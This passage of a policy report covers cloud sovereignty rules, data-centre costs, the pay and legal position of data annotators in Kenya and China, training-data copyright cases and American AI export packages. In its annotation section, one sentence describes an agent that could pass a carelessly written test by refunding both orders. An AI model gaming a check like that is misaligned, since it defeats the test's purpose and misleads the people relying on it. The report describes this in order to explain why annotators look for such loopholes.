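The European Commission calls the framework "non-discriminatory" and points out that providers from partner countries can qualify. For level 3, a partner country must have adequate data protection and an open cloud market. It must also lack the power to make providers disrupt their services, apply sanctions that European law doesn't recognise, or withhold the latest technology. The United States would probably fail under its current law, whatever Amazon or Google promised. The rules do treat companies differently depending on who owns them, so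 the Commission would do better to argue that the risk comes from the owner's government. The International Criminal Court case supports that argument for sanctions.

Governments elsewhere take similar precautions. The Pentagon generally requires cloud providers to keep its data on American territory. The World Trade Organization's agreement on public procurement, which binds both the EU and the United States, allows exceptions necessary to protect public order. This is probably why the Commission uses that term so often. To rely on the exception, the EU would need to show why a particular service needs European owners, which would be easier for police files than for a library catalogue.

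Other critics think the proposal would change too little. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, a report for Open Future, Irion and Warso (2026) argue that the proposal is more likely to preserve the status quo than to help build a European open-source alternative. They think the Commission treats dependence as a problem of information security. Their criticism has some force, because a government that classed most of its work as irrelevant to public order could keep buying American services at level 1. The Commission also aims to have Europe's most sensitive data "stored in Europe", as quoted in Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*, but American companies already offer this in Frankfurt.

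### The bill for one gigawatt

Suppose a European company builds a one-gigawatt AI data centre in Europe. In August 2025 Jensen Huang put the cost of a gigawatt at $50 billion to $60 billion, including about $35 billion for Nvidia's products. This example assumes a total of $55 billion, with $12 million per megawatt for the buildings, cooling and electrical equipment, and the remainder after Nvidia's share for other computing equipment. Electricity costs $110 per megawatt-hour, and the site runs at 85 per cent of full power for five years.

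| Item | Cost | Main suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia accelerators and networking | $35 billion | United States, Taiwan, South Korea |
| Other servers, storage and networking | $8 billion | United States and Asia |
| Buildings, cooling and electrical equipment | $12 billion | Mostly Europe |
| Electricity for five years | $4 billion | Mostly Europe |

American and Asian suppliers receive at least $43 billion of the $59 billion, or 73 per cent. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75 per cent, so it keeps roughly $26 billion of its $35 billion before paying for research and other overheads. A little of the rest returns to Europe when TSMC buys machines from ASML.

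Connect Europe considers affordable energy one of the main unsolved problems for European data centres. For this data centre, halving the electricity price would save only $2 billion over five years. A late grid connection could cost far more. If the computing equipment loses its value evenly over five years, each year it stands idle costs $8.6 billion, about ten times the annual electricity bill. Energy prices matter more to telecoms operators, whose ordinary servers cost much less per kilowatt than AI accelerators.

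The foreign share also grows with time, because the buildings outlast the chips. If the owner replaces all the computing equipment after five years at the same price, American and Asian suppliers will have received $86 billion of $106 billion after ten years, or 81 per cent. A European owner would keep the rental profits that would otherwise go to an American cloud company. If it had no American business to protect, it could also keep serving a customer under American sanctions. But it would still need Nvidia, and perhaps the US Commerce Department, to agree to the next $35 billion order.

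## Who labels the data, and who protects them?

Even with enough accelerators, a developer needs people to show its models what a good answer looks like. This work, called data annotation or data labelling, includes labelling, ranking, writing and checking training and test data. American companies mostly buy it through contractors, many of them abroad. The Chinese government promotes it as an industry, often in poorer regions. The EU regulates working conditions but does little to organise the work.

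### What annotators do

The oldest tasks are simple. An annotator draws a box around every cyclist in a street photograph so that a driverless car's model can learn to recognise them. Filters for harmful content also learn from examples, which people must first view and sort. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) reports that Michael Geoffrey Asia, a Kenyan annotator, spent eight hours a day labelling pornography frame by frame. In a second job, he exchanged sexual messages with strangers as the human behind "AI" companions. He developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder.

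Chatbots created a different kind of task, in which an annotator reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The developer trains a second model to predict these choices, then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher with that model. The annotators' judgement and the instructions they followed therefore affect how the chatbot answers its users.

As models improved, ordinary readers could no longer tell which of two answers about law or chemistry was better, so developers hired specialists. A doctor might write a difficult case and a scoring guide that gives points for ordering the right scan and deducts points for missing a dangerous drug interaction. A model can then use the guide to grade thousands of attempts.

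Annotators build test environments for agents, which carry out tasks with software. One might contain a copy of an online shop, an instruction to refund one of a customer's two orders, and a program that checks the shop's records afterwards. The annotator also has to look for loopholes, because an agent that refunds both orders could pass a carelessly written check.

### From contract to wage

The AI company writes the instructions and sets an accuracy standard. A vendor agrees a price, recruits and trains the workers, checks their output and delivers it. Some vendors employ people in offices, as the American company Sama did in Nairobi. Others run websites where freelancers log in from home.

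Workers often don't know whose model they are training. *The politics of artificial intelligence supply chains* (Muldoon, Valdivia and Badger, 2025) notes that many companies treat their suppliers' identities as strategic secrets, which makes it harder for regulators to find harm and decide who should prevent it.

In late 2021 OpenAI signed contracts worth about $200,000 for Sama to label descriptions of violence, hate speech and sexual abuse. TIME reported in January 2023 that OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, of which the workers took home between $1.32 and $2. Sama gave a higher range for their pay. The table applies these rates to the workers' nine-hour shifts.

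| Payment | Per hour | Per shift |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI to Sama | $12.50 | $112.50 |
| Worker's take-home pay, according to TIME | $1.32 to $2 | $11.88 to $18 |
| Worker's take-home pay, according to Sama | $1.46 to $3.74 | $13.14 to $33.66 |

Sama said the fee covered premises, benefits, team leaders and quality checkers as well as wages, so the difference was not all profit. Even so, a worker on $2 an hour took home 16 per cent of what OpenAI paid. Doubling that wage would have raised OpenAI's bill by about 16 per cent, before any extra tax.

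### Kenya after Sama

These rates were low compared with the client's fee, but many applicants had worse alternatives. *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit* (Vota, 2026) describes a randomised trial by the economists David Atkin and Antoinette Schoar with 1,115 young people in Nairobi who had applied for Sama's training. Those who received both training and a referral to a job at Sama earned 37 per cent more than the comparison group. Women earned 60 per cent more. Those who received only the training had gained nothing after two and a half years, so the benefit came from access to the job.

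Pay at Sama's centre was about $301 a month with benefits, or about $1.54 an hour for a 45-hour week. This was roughly 2.5 times Kenya's formal minimum wage. But the trial took place while Sama was hiring for a large client, so it couldn't measure what happens when such a client leaves.

Meta had used Sama for data labelling since 2017 but ended a major contract with it in April 2026. Sama announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). In November, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that the company was selling its assets and closing down. In a letter to its creditors, Sama blamed lawsuits, but losing the Meta contract, which had supported much of its Nairobi business, must also have hurt the company.

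The most important of these lawsuits concern content moderators, who reviewed Facebook posts. Sama employed both moderators and annotators, and both need to know whether they can sue the client as well as the vendor. In March 2023, 183 moderators sued over their dismissal. Meta replied that it was not based in Kenya and did not employ them, but a judge called Meta their "true employer", partly because they worked in Facebook's software, according to Conflict of Laws, a legal blog. On that reasoning, an annotator who uses the client's software would have a stronger claim against the client than one who uses the vendor's.

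In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that content moderators could sue Meta in Kenya. Some of them said they were paid $414 a month to watch horrific content for eight hours a day, according to ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*. Meta and Sama have defended their employment practices. Ground News' *Kenya* (2026) reported that the labour court ruled in favour of 187 former moderators in April 2026. Meta has appealed against earlier decisions, so any compensation could still take years.

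According to Tech in Africa, a 2024 Kenyan bill would make outsourcing vendors liable for their employees' claims, and vendors could not argue that somebody else had benefited from the work. Tech workers challenged the bill in the High Court in September 2025, arguing that technology companies had lobbied for it, Nderi (2025) reports in *Kenya*. A clear right to sue the vendor would help if the vendor had money, but after Sama's collapse, workers who could claim only from Sama would have to rely on whatever assets remained. A separate bill would let people sue foreign companies that are not registered in Kenya, The Star (2025) reported.

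### What annotators want

Asia is now secretary general of the Data Labelers Association, which gained 339 members in its first week, according to Computer Weekly's *Kenyan AI workers form Data Labelers Association*. The association wants better pay and benefits, mental health care and an end to harsh confidentiality agreements. Its president, Joan Kinyua, told the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, that annotators should know whom they work for and what they are helping to build. She also wants normal working hours, paid holidays, medical cover and protection against companies that close workers' accounts without good reason.

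Kinyua objects to the idea that annotation is a stepping stone to a "real" job, since people have been doing it for a decade. Sama's founders had hoped workers would move on within two years. If many stay longer, as she says, they need pensions and promotion more than another introductory course.

Sama said its staff received living wages, full medical benefits and counselling at work, according to Tech-ish, a Kenyan technology site. Working conditions at other vendors may be worse, and a vendor that improves them on its own risks losing contracts to a cheaper rival. The Data Labelers Association is therefore working with Kenya's Ministry of Labour to draft a code of conduct for employers, WageIndicator's *Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers* reports. It has also agreed on joint demands with data workers in Germany, according to SUPERRR Lab's *Data workers demand safe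 and fair conditions*.

### Experts on contract

Expert annotators earn far more. Mercor, an American company that recruits doctors, lawyers and other specialists for AI developers, said in October 2025 that its more than 30,000 contractors earned over $85 an hour on average. That is more than 40 times the $2 an hour that Sama's best-paid workers on the OpenAI project took home, according to TIME. But contractors have no guarantee of work next week, and they usually pay for their own insurance and holidays.

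Several have gone to court over their status. In December 2024 a former worker sued Scale AI, one of the largest American vendors, in California, claiming that it had underpaid him and wrongly treated him as a contractor. Its competitor Surge AI faced a similar suit in May 2025. California law generally presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company can prove three things:

- It does not control how the person does the work.
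- The work is outside its usual business.
- The person has an independent trade or business of the same kind.

The second condition is difficult for an annotation company to meet, because annotation is its usual business. An employee can claim overtime and at least the minimum wage for every hour, including training that a contractor might do unpaid. Scale has said it follows the law. The US Labor Department dropped its investigation of the company in May 2025, so contractors have to rely largely on private lawsuits. A victory in California wouldn't directly help someone doing the same tasks in Nairobi.

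### China's annotation cities

The Chinese government treats annotation as an industry to develop. In May 2024 it chose seven cities as annotation bases: Chengdu, Shenyang, Hefei, Changsha, Haikou, Baoding and Datong. In January 2025 the NDRC and three other bodies published a plan for the sector to grow by an average of more than 20 per cent a year until 2027. The planners want more specialised vendors, better automatic tools, more training and more orders from public bodies. Wider use of AI under AI Plus should also increase demand for annotation.

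In 2025 officials reported that about 58,000 people worked in annotation in the seven bases. Several of the cities are richer provincial capitals, but Datong is a coal-mining city that needs new jobs. Muldoon and colleagues mention "inland sourcing", in which Chinese technology companies send annotation to cheaper regions within China. The companies save money, local officials bring jobs to their regions, and the data stay under Chinese law.

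A Chinese annotator who wants to sue a client in Beijing doesn't face the dispute over jurisdiction that delayed the Kenyan moderators. The government has also recognised "AI trainer" as an occupation with official skill levels since 2020, the kind of recognition Kinyua wants. But Chinese law does not allow independent trade unions, so annotators cannot form one to bargain with vendors.

Some of the lowest-paid workers are students. The news site Rest of World reported in 2023 that vocational schools were sending students to annotation companies as interns, some for less than the local minimum wage. Many needed the internship to graduate, so they could not easily refuse. Under national rules, interns who work fairly independently should normally earn at least 80 per cent of the standard wage for the job or its lowest pay grade. Even if companies follow the rules, interns earn little where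 the standard wage is low. The 2027 target is for the sector's growth, so local officials could meet it without raising anyone's pay.

### Do European laws reach Nairobi?

The EU's main law on this kind of work is the Platform Work Directive of October 2024. Thoughts of European's *Zero for 27* (2026) explains that if a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes that person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) adds that workers gain the right to information about automated systems and to human review of significant decisions. If software closed an annotator's account, she could therefore ask a person to reconsider.

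Member states had until 2 December 2026 to turn the directive into national law. Only Italy, Slovakia, Estonia and Lithuania met the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). Germany still had no draft bill in early November. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) warn in *Employees without Employers* that German food-delivery platforms use subcontractors to avoid employing riders directly. Annotation companies could do the same, although the directive requires governments to protect people who work through intermediaries.

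The directive covers only work done in the EU. It may protect an annotator in Milan who labels images for an American platform, but it does not protect one in Nairobi who works on the same dataset.

The EU's due-diligence directive could reach further, because it requires large companies to look for abuses among their suppliers and address them. In December 2025, EU legislators agreed to limit it to EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, and to foreign companies with that much turnover in the EU. Meta and Microsoft earn enough in Europe to qualify, and an annotation vendor could count as one of their suppliers. But the obligations don't begin until July 2029, and legislators removed the common EU rules on suing companies for damages, so a Kenyan annotator would have to rely on the law of a particular member state.

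From December 2027, the EU's forced-labour regulation will keep products made with forced labour off the EU market. Forced labour means work that people have not freely accepted and do under threat of a penalty, so low pay alone does not qualify. The ban covers goods but not services, so officials could apply it more easily to a robot than to an online chatbot.

EU data-protection law has helped at least one former Sama moderator. Kauna Malgwi, who was living in Nigeria, used it to request her records because Sama had an office in the Netherlands. She received some payslips and part of her confidentiality agreement, according to an article shared by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. Facebook's reply also showed that Sama had sent it information about her. Such records can help a worker prove who controlled her work, but they don't improve her conditions.

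A new treaty, Convention No. 193, offers a more direct route. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, adopted it on 12 June 2026 by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions (European Public Law Organization, 2026). Human Rights Watch (2026) calls it the first global treaty with binding labour standards for gig work. It covers pay, safety, social security and decisions by algorithms. Digital Watch's *ILO adopts Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* (2026) lists data work among the activities the convention addresses.

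The Standard (2026) reported that groups of Kenyan annotators and moderators had hoped for such a convention. Governments now have to decide whether to ratify it, according to *ILO adopts global standard on platform work* (2026), by the law-firm alliance Ius Laboris. If Kenya ratifies it, annotators who find work through websites should benefit. Those who work in an ordinary office might not, because the convention applies to digital labour platforms.

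| Law | Status in December 2026 | Can it help an annotator in Nairobi? |
|---|---|---|
| Platform Work Directive | Four countries met the deadline | No |
| Due-diligence directive | Applies from July 2029 | Indirectly, if the client is very large |
| Forced-labour regulation | Applies from December 2027 | Only in extreme cases, and probably only for goods |
| EU data-protection law | In force | Sometimes, with access to records |
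| ILO Convention No. 193 | Open to ratification | If Kenya ratifies it and the employer is a platform |

### Is annotation a source of power?

Models depend on annotation, but AI companies can find annotators in many countries. That keeps annotation from being a chokepoint, which needs few suppliers and slow substitutes. Kinyua compares Kenya's educated, English-speaking workforce to a cake that its president is giving away instead of selling at the highest price. But if Kenya's government demanded much higher wages on its own, clients could move annotation elsewhere. Facebook's moderation work reportedly moved from Kenya to Ghana, according to Tech-ish. Kenya would have more bargaining power if Ghana, the Philippines and other competitors enforced the same standards, which is one reason the ILO convention matters.

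Some knowledge is harder to replace. A developer that wants a model to speak natural Swahili needs people who speak it well, but those speakers live in several countries. Specialists in a narrow field of medicine may be scarcer, but they can usually choose between vendors, so one vendor can't easily withhold their work from a developer.

Even the largest vendors have limited power over their clients. In June 2025 Meta agreed to buy 49 per cent of Scale AI for about $14.3 billion. Within days, Reuters reported that Google, Scale's biggest customer, planned to leave because it feared that Meta would learn about its research. Google could find other suppliers, and its concern was reasonable because a vendor that works for several developers can see which skills each is trying to teach its models.

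A government with authority over such a vendor might obtain that information too. This would be an example of Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect, and it would favour the United States, where several leading vendors are based. China's domestic industry reduces its exposure to this risk but gives it little power over foreign developers, because they don't depend on annotators in Datong.

### Is automation removing the work?

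Models can already do many of the simpler labelling tasks. In 2023, researchers at the University of Zurich found that ChatGPT labelled texts more accurately than online workers on most of the tasks they tested, at about a thirtieth of the cost. Models have improved greatly since then. Developers also use them to rank answers, and a program can check much of the work in mathematics and coding without a person.

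Developers still need people to decide what the program or model should reward. In September 2025 Business Insider reported that Elon Musk's xAI had dismissed about 500 general annotators and planned to increase its specialists tenfold. This suggests demand is shifting towards expertise, although a hiring plan is weak evidence of how many people the company will eventually employ.

More recent job losses are harder to interpret. Scale AI cut dozens of jobs from its frontier data team in December 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*). The company said it was reorganising and still investing in that business. Sama made 1,108 people in Nairobi redundant after losing a contract with Meta, which may have automated the work or given it to another vendor.

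The growth in expert work will help few displaced annotators unless they already have the right qualifications. A short course can't qualify an image labeller as a cardiologist. In Atkin and Schoar's trial, Sama's training did not raise incomes without a job referral, so governments that offer displaced annotators only training are likely to disappoint them.

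## Who may use which training data?

Annotators produce only a small part of the data that a model learns from. Most of it is text, images and recordings that people made for other purposes. A developer needs both a copy of this material and a legal right to use it, and often has only one of them. A program can quickly copy a public web page, but somebody usually owns the text. A hospital has its own scans, but privacy law restricts what it may do with them.

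| Kind of data | What a model can learn from it | Usual obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | Language and general knowledge | Copyright; sites that block crawlers |
| Books | Long arguments and stories | Copyright; the cost of buying and scanning |
| Personal data | How people talk, shop or fall ill | Privacy law |
| Industrial and government records | Specialised tasks, such as spotting a failing turbine | Secrecy; holders who won't share |
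| Model-generated data | Worked solutions and practice tasks | Errors; the terms of the model's owner |

Technical barriers also limit which data developers can use. Many start from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. More than two fifths of its pages are in English and about a twentieth are in Chinese. Much Chinese writing is inside apps such as WeChat, which outside crawlers cannot reach. Chinese developers therefore rely heavily on foreign web pages, regardless of what Chinese law permits.

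### Fair use in American courts

American copyright law has no special rule for AI training. Developers who copy works without permission rely on fair use, a general defence under which judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the original. Judges are more likely to accept the defence if the copying is transformative, meaning that it serves a new purpose, and less likely to if the resulting product replaces the original. Since judges decide case by case, a developer may learn whether its copying was legal only after a lawsuit. Information is Beautiful's *Who's Suing Whom in AI?* (2026) counted more than 100 suits against AI companies by June 2026, most of them over copyright.

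Two federal judges in California applied the fair-use test to chatbot training in June 2025. William Alsup found that Anthropic's training on books was highly transformative and therefore lawful. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, but only because the plaintiffs had not produced evidence of market harm. He thought other authors could win by showing that models flood the market with competing books, an argument known as market dilution. Both judges tied their rulings to the evidence before them (EconoTimes, *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*, 2026).

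The first appeals court to rule on AI training decided against the developer. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, held that ROSS Intelligence had unlawfully copied 2,243 headnotes from Thomson Reuters' legal database, Westlaw. A headnote is an editor's short summary of a point of law in a court opinion. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how ROSS's contractors used headnotes to write training questions and graded passages from court opinions as answers. ROSS never showed the headnotes to its users, but the judges looked at what the finished product was for and found that ROSS, like Westlaw, helped lawyers find relevant law. They wrote that ease, unlike necessity, "is not a justification for copying," and ROSS could have based its questions on some ten million free court opinions instead.

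ROSS's system retrieved passages but did not generate text, so the ruling does not settle how the law applies to chatbots. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers still expect the parties in other AI cases to test its reasoning almost immediately. The ruling should help a publisher most when a chatbot does the same job as the publisher, such as answering questions about the news. ROSS also accepted responsibility for what its contractors had copied, so developers can't assume that outsourcing annotation removes the legal risk.

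The New York Times and other publishers make that kind of complaint against OpenAI and Microsoft. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the parties asked Judge Sidney Stein in September to decide the fair-use question without a trial, and that he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders in November. OpenAI cites 20 of them, including one from the US government, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). The publishers claim rights in 10.8 million works. If the court counted each one separately, the legal minimum of $750 in damages per work would come to $8.1 billion.

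OpenAI told the court that its expert had found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). If the count is right, ChatGPT rarely reproduces articles word for word, but the count leaves out close paraphrases, which can also save a reader a visit to the newspaper's site.

### What Anthropic's $1.5 billion paid for

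Anthropic had also downloaded more than seven million books from pirate libraries and kept them in a permanent collection. Alsup held that this was not fair use, even though training on books was. Anthropic settled before a jury could set damages. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval to the $1.5 billion settlement on 20 July 2026 and rejected arguments that it was too small, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026).

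The settlement covers about 482,000 books, far fewer than Anthropic downloaded, partly because it leaves out duplicates and books without a timely copyright registration. The table compares the payment with what American law allows and with the price of buying the books, assuming $20 a copy.

| | Per book | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement | About $3,100 | $1.5 billion |
| Legal minimum | $750 | $360 million |
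| Legal maximum for wilful copying | $150,000 | $72 billion |
| Buying one copy | $20 | $10 million |

Lawyers' fees come out of the fund, and many authors must share their payment with a publisher. Authors and publishers had claimed about 91 per cent of the books by the time the judge approved the settlement, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026).

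Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files, and the authors gave up only their claims over its past conduct. They can still sue over text that Claude produces. The settlement sets no precedent, and no appeals court reviewed Alsup's view that training is lawful. He also allowed Anthropic to buy printed books, scan them and throw them away. By his reasoning, a developer can lawfully obtain a book for the price of one copy, and the author gets nothing if that copy is second-hand.

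### Americans' data and China

The United States has no general federal privacy law, and state laws often exempt information that people have made public. The federal government is stricter about data that could reach China. Under a Justice Department rule in force since April 2025, Americans may not sell or license bulk sensitive data to companies or people linked to China, Russia, Iran or three other countries. The threshold for bulk varies by type of data and applies to the total over 12 months.

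| Type of data | The rule applies above |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Fingerprints and other biometric data | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health or financial records | 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as a device number with an email address | 100,000 people |

The rule covers data even if it has been anonymised or encrypted. It can also apply to models. In one of the Justice Department's examples, an American company may not license a chatbot to a Chinese customer because the chatbot can reproduce the health records in its training data. Companies may still sign contracts that give Chinese suppliers, staff or investors access to most of these types of data if they follow federal security requirements. The rule protects patients and soldiers better than it protects an American lead in AI, because it does not cover publicly available text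 and Chinese developers can still copy American websites.

### The European opt-out

EU legislators wrote an exception for text and data mining into copyright law in 2019, before ChatGPT existed. They defined this mining as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data" to generate information. Anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for this purpose unless the copyright holder has opted out. Research organisations have a separate exception, from which copyright holders cannot opt out.

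On 3 November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an advocate general who advises the EU's highest court, concluded that the exception generally covers the training of language models. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) summarises his advice in a lawsuit that Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, brought against Google. According to KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026), he would bar developers from using obvious pirate sites or bypassing technical protection, and would require them to respect a machine-readable opt-out, such as robots.txt, a file that lists which pages crawlers should not visit.

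The court may never adopt the view on training in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026). Szpunar advised the judges to reject the questions about training as hypothetical, because nothing showed that Google had trained on Like Company's articles. He also described some of his views on hypothetical matters as provisional.

He wanted the judges to concentrate on the answers Google's chatbot, Gemini, gives about the news. Gemini fetches current articles and composes a reply from them. It can lawfully repeat the facts, which nobody owns. But Google may infringe the publisher's rights if it bypasses a paywall, or if the reply copies an article's wording so closely that the user no longer needs the original.

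Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, objects that the opinion assumes publishers can bargain, though no competition authority has found that they can. A publisher that shuts out Google's search crawler loses readers who would have found it through Google. Google offers a separate opt-out for training, and OpenAI, Google and Microsoft plan to respect a common robots.txt signal against training. But KIberblick points out that the new signal does not cover articles fetched for live answers.

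In December 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Hamburg, Germany, rejected a photographer's claim against LAION, a non-profit group that had compiled links to billions of images. A photo agency had forbidden automated copying in its terms of use, but the court found that crawlers in 2021 could not have interpreted such a notice. Szpunar similarly thinks that terms of use can be binding once crawlers can reliably interpret them. Better language models may therefore make more plain-language notices binding.

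A month earlier, a Munich court had ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters. OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine German songs and could reproduce them. The judges held that the exception covers copying for analysis but not a copy that stays in the model. If higher courts agree, developers will have to prevent memorisation or buy licences.

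Authors also need to know which works a developer used. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Szpunar recommends using this summary to check whether developers respect opt-outs, but it is poorly suited to that. The European Commission's template asks large companies to list only the top 10 per cent of the web domains they copied from, by amount of content. A local newspaper may not appear, and one that does can't tell from the summary whether the developer copied it before or after it opted out.

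### Opening Europe's records

With its Data Union Strategy of November 2025, the Commission wants to give developers more data from companies, hospitals and public bodies. It plans data labs, linked to the EU's AI factories, to help companies pool, clean and anonymise their records. Since September 2025 the Data Act has also let users of connected machines share the machines' data with other companies. A farmer could pass a tractor's sensor readings to a start-up that trains a model to predict breakdowns.

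Much of this data sharing is voluntary, and manufacturers have little reason to help competitors. The EU will require hospitals to make health data available for approved research, including training algorithms, but for most types of data the requirement starts only in 2029.

Under the GDPR, developers also need a legal basis to train on personal data. They usually claim a "legitimate interest", which allows them to use the data without consent if their interest outweighs that of the people concerned. In May 2025 Cologne's Higher Regional Court accepted this argument in urgent proceedings and refused to stop Meta from training on public posts by adult Facebook and Instagram users, who could object to the use of their data.

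The Commission has proposed writing this basis into the GDPR. The proposal would also allow small amounts of sensitive data to remain in a training set after reasonable efforts to remove them, and it would narrow the definition of personal data. Small developers would gain legal certainty, but Meta would benefit more because it already has its users' posts. Users who don't want their data used would have to find each company's objection form before training starts, because it is hard to remove the data's influence from a trained model.

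### Data as a factor of production

Since 2019 Chinese leaders have classed data as a factor of production, like land, labour and capital. They want organisations to trade and pool unused records. In 2022 they tried to avoid the question of who owns data by separating three rights: to hold it, to process and use it, and to sell products made from it. A hospital could keep its scans while a company trained a model on them and sold the resulting tool. Since 2024 companies have also been able to count data as an asset on their balance sheets.

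China's National Data Administration, founded in 2023, coordinates a programme to build high-quality datasets. It reported more than 35,000 of them by the end of June 2025, totalling over 400 petabytes. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens (word fragments), or about 60 terabytes at four bytes each. The official datasets are more than 6,000 times as large, so they must consist mainly of images, video and sensor readings. Size is a poor guide to their usefulness, and sales are a better one. Officials put the total trade in such datasets at nearly 4 billion yuan (about $560 million), little more than a third of Anthropic's settlement.

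Chinese copyright law has no explicit exception for training. Regulators require developers to respect intellectual property, but courts have been fairly lenient. In 2024 judges in Hangzhou held a platform liable for helping users make pictures of the Japanese superhero Ultraman, but were more tolerant of using works for training. In another Ultraman case that year, a Guangzhou court awarded 10,000 yuan (about $1,400), less than half of what Anthropic agreed to pay per book to settle an American copyright lawsuit.

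The Chinese government is much stricter about what the data contain. Under a national standard in force since November 2025, GB/T 45654-2025, developers of public chatbots have to check a random sample from each source before they collect from it. If more than 5 per cent of the sample is unlawful or harmful, they may not use the source. For example, if a developer checks 1,000 posts from a forum and finds 60 that break the rules, it has to give up the whole forum, although the other 940 posts were acceptable. Developers test the data again after collecting them.

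Reviewers then check at least 4,000 items from the complete training set by hand, and at least 96 per cent must pass. A 2024 technical document first set out this method. Unlawful content includes incitement against the state as well as pornography and terrorism. A foreign newspaper could therefore fail because of its political coverage, and the developer would lose the paper's science reporting too. The standard is formally voluntary, but officials use it when they review public AI services.

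### Who gets the most data, and who pays

American developers have the best access to text and books. Federal copyright law gives them no fixed duty to respect opt-outs, and Alsup's ruling lets them acquire books cheaply. Authors lose the most under these rules, but developers still face the risk that Stein or an appeals court will decide differently. Large companies can bear that risk more easily than start-ups.

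The EU gives authors more control, but developers lose some training data as a result. In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief funded by Meta, Biga (2026) argues that no law can maximise both developers' access and data owners' income, and considers the opt-out a reasonable compromise. Biga warns that countries with tighter restrictions may lack models suited to their own language and culture. The opt-out also affects developers outside Europe, because the AI Act requires anyone who sells a general-purpose model in the EU to have a policy for respecting it, wherever the model was trained.

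Chinese officials are better placed than American or European officials to open industrial and government records, since the state owns many of the organisations that hold them. Access to these records should help developers of factory and medical systems more than developers of chatbots. Patients and employees have little say in how the records are used. Chinese users also get chatbots that have learned less about forbidden subjects.

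American, European and Chinese developers all copy much the same web, so none of the three regimes gives its own developers exclusive use of public text. The differences in copyright law therefore matter more for who gets paid than for which of the three leads.

### Data from models and users

Public text is also running short. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the usable stock was about 300 trillion tokens and that developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. One response is to train on synthetic data, which models generate. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that models get worse when each is trained on the previous one's output, because rare patterns disappear. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same year that developers can avoid this by adding synthetic data to human data instead of replacing the human data. Microsoft's small Phi-4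 model, trained largely on synthetic data, beat GPT-4o, which had generated much of that data, on some science and mathematics tests.

Synthetic data works best when a program can check the answers. A model can write a thousand solutions to a mathematics problem, and the developer keeps the correct ones. Compute then replaces some of the human text, which favours developers with the most accelerators. But a program can't determine from old text who won yesterday's election or how a new drug affected a patient, so news and hospital records keep their value. Developers who generate data with a rival's model may also face a dispute over its terms of use.

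Data from users is harder to copy. When a programmer accepts or rewrites a chatbot's code, the chatbot's developer learns whether the code worked on an unpublished task. OpenAI may train on consumers' conversations unless they opt out, but by default it doesn't train on those of business customers. Companies with popular products get the most of this data, which favours OpenAI and Google in much of the world and ByteDance and Tencent in China. Chinese developers who release open-weight models give up part of this advantage, because they can't see what people do with copies running on the users' own machines.

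## Whose models and applications will other countries adopt?

Most countries will never train a leading model, so their governments and companies will have to get one from abroad. American officials want them to buy a complete system, or at least to rent American models over the internet. Chinese developers let them download a model and run it themselves. European officials are mainly trying to get Europeans to use AI more, and to choose European models where good ones exist.

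The Washington Examiner opinion article *America has a plan to win the AI export race* argues that a country that builds its hospitals or power grids on American AI also adopts American standards. It calls this choice "nearly impossible to reverse once the infrastructure is in place". If that is right, the United States is unlikely to win back any country that builds on a Chinese model.

### What an American package contains

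In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program. The department invited companies to form consortia in April 2026. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) lists five layers that each consortium has to supply:

- chips, servers, storage, networks and cloud services
- data pipelines and labelling systems
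- models
- security for the models and systems
- applications for a field such as health care or farming

An American company must lead each consortium, and Americans must own at least 51 per cent of the company behind any closed model. A consortium may use an open-weight model from a friendly country if an American-owned company installs, adapts and supports it. It may not use open-weight models from China, even if an American company runs them.

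The department makes an exception for "national champions", foreign companies that supply the models or most of the hardware in a package for their own country. The French developer Mistral could therefore provide a closed model in a package for France, but not in one for Morocco.

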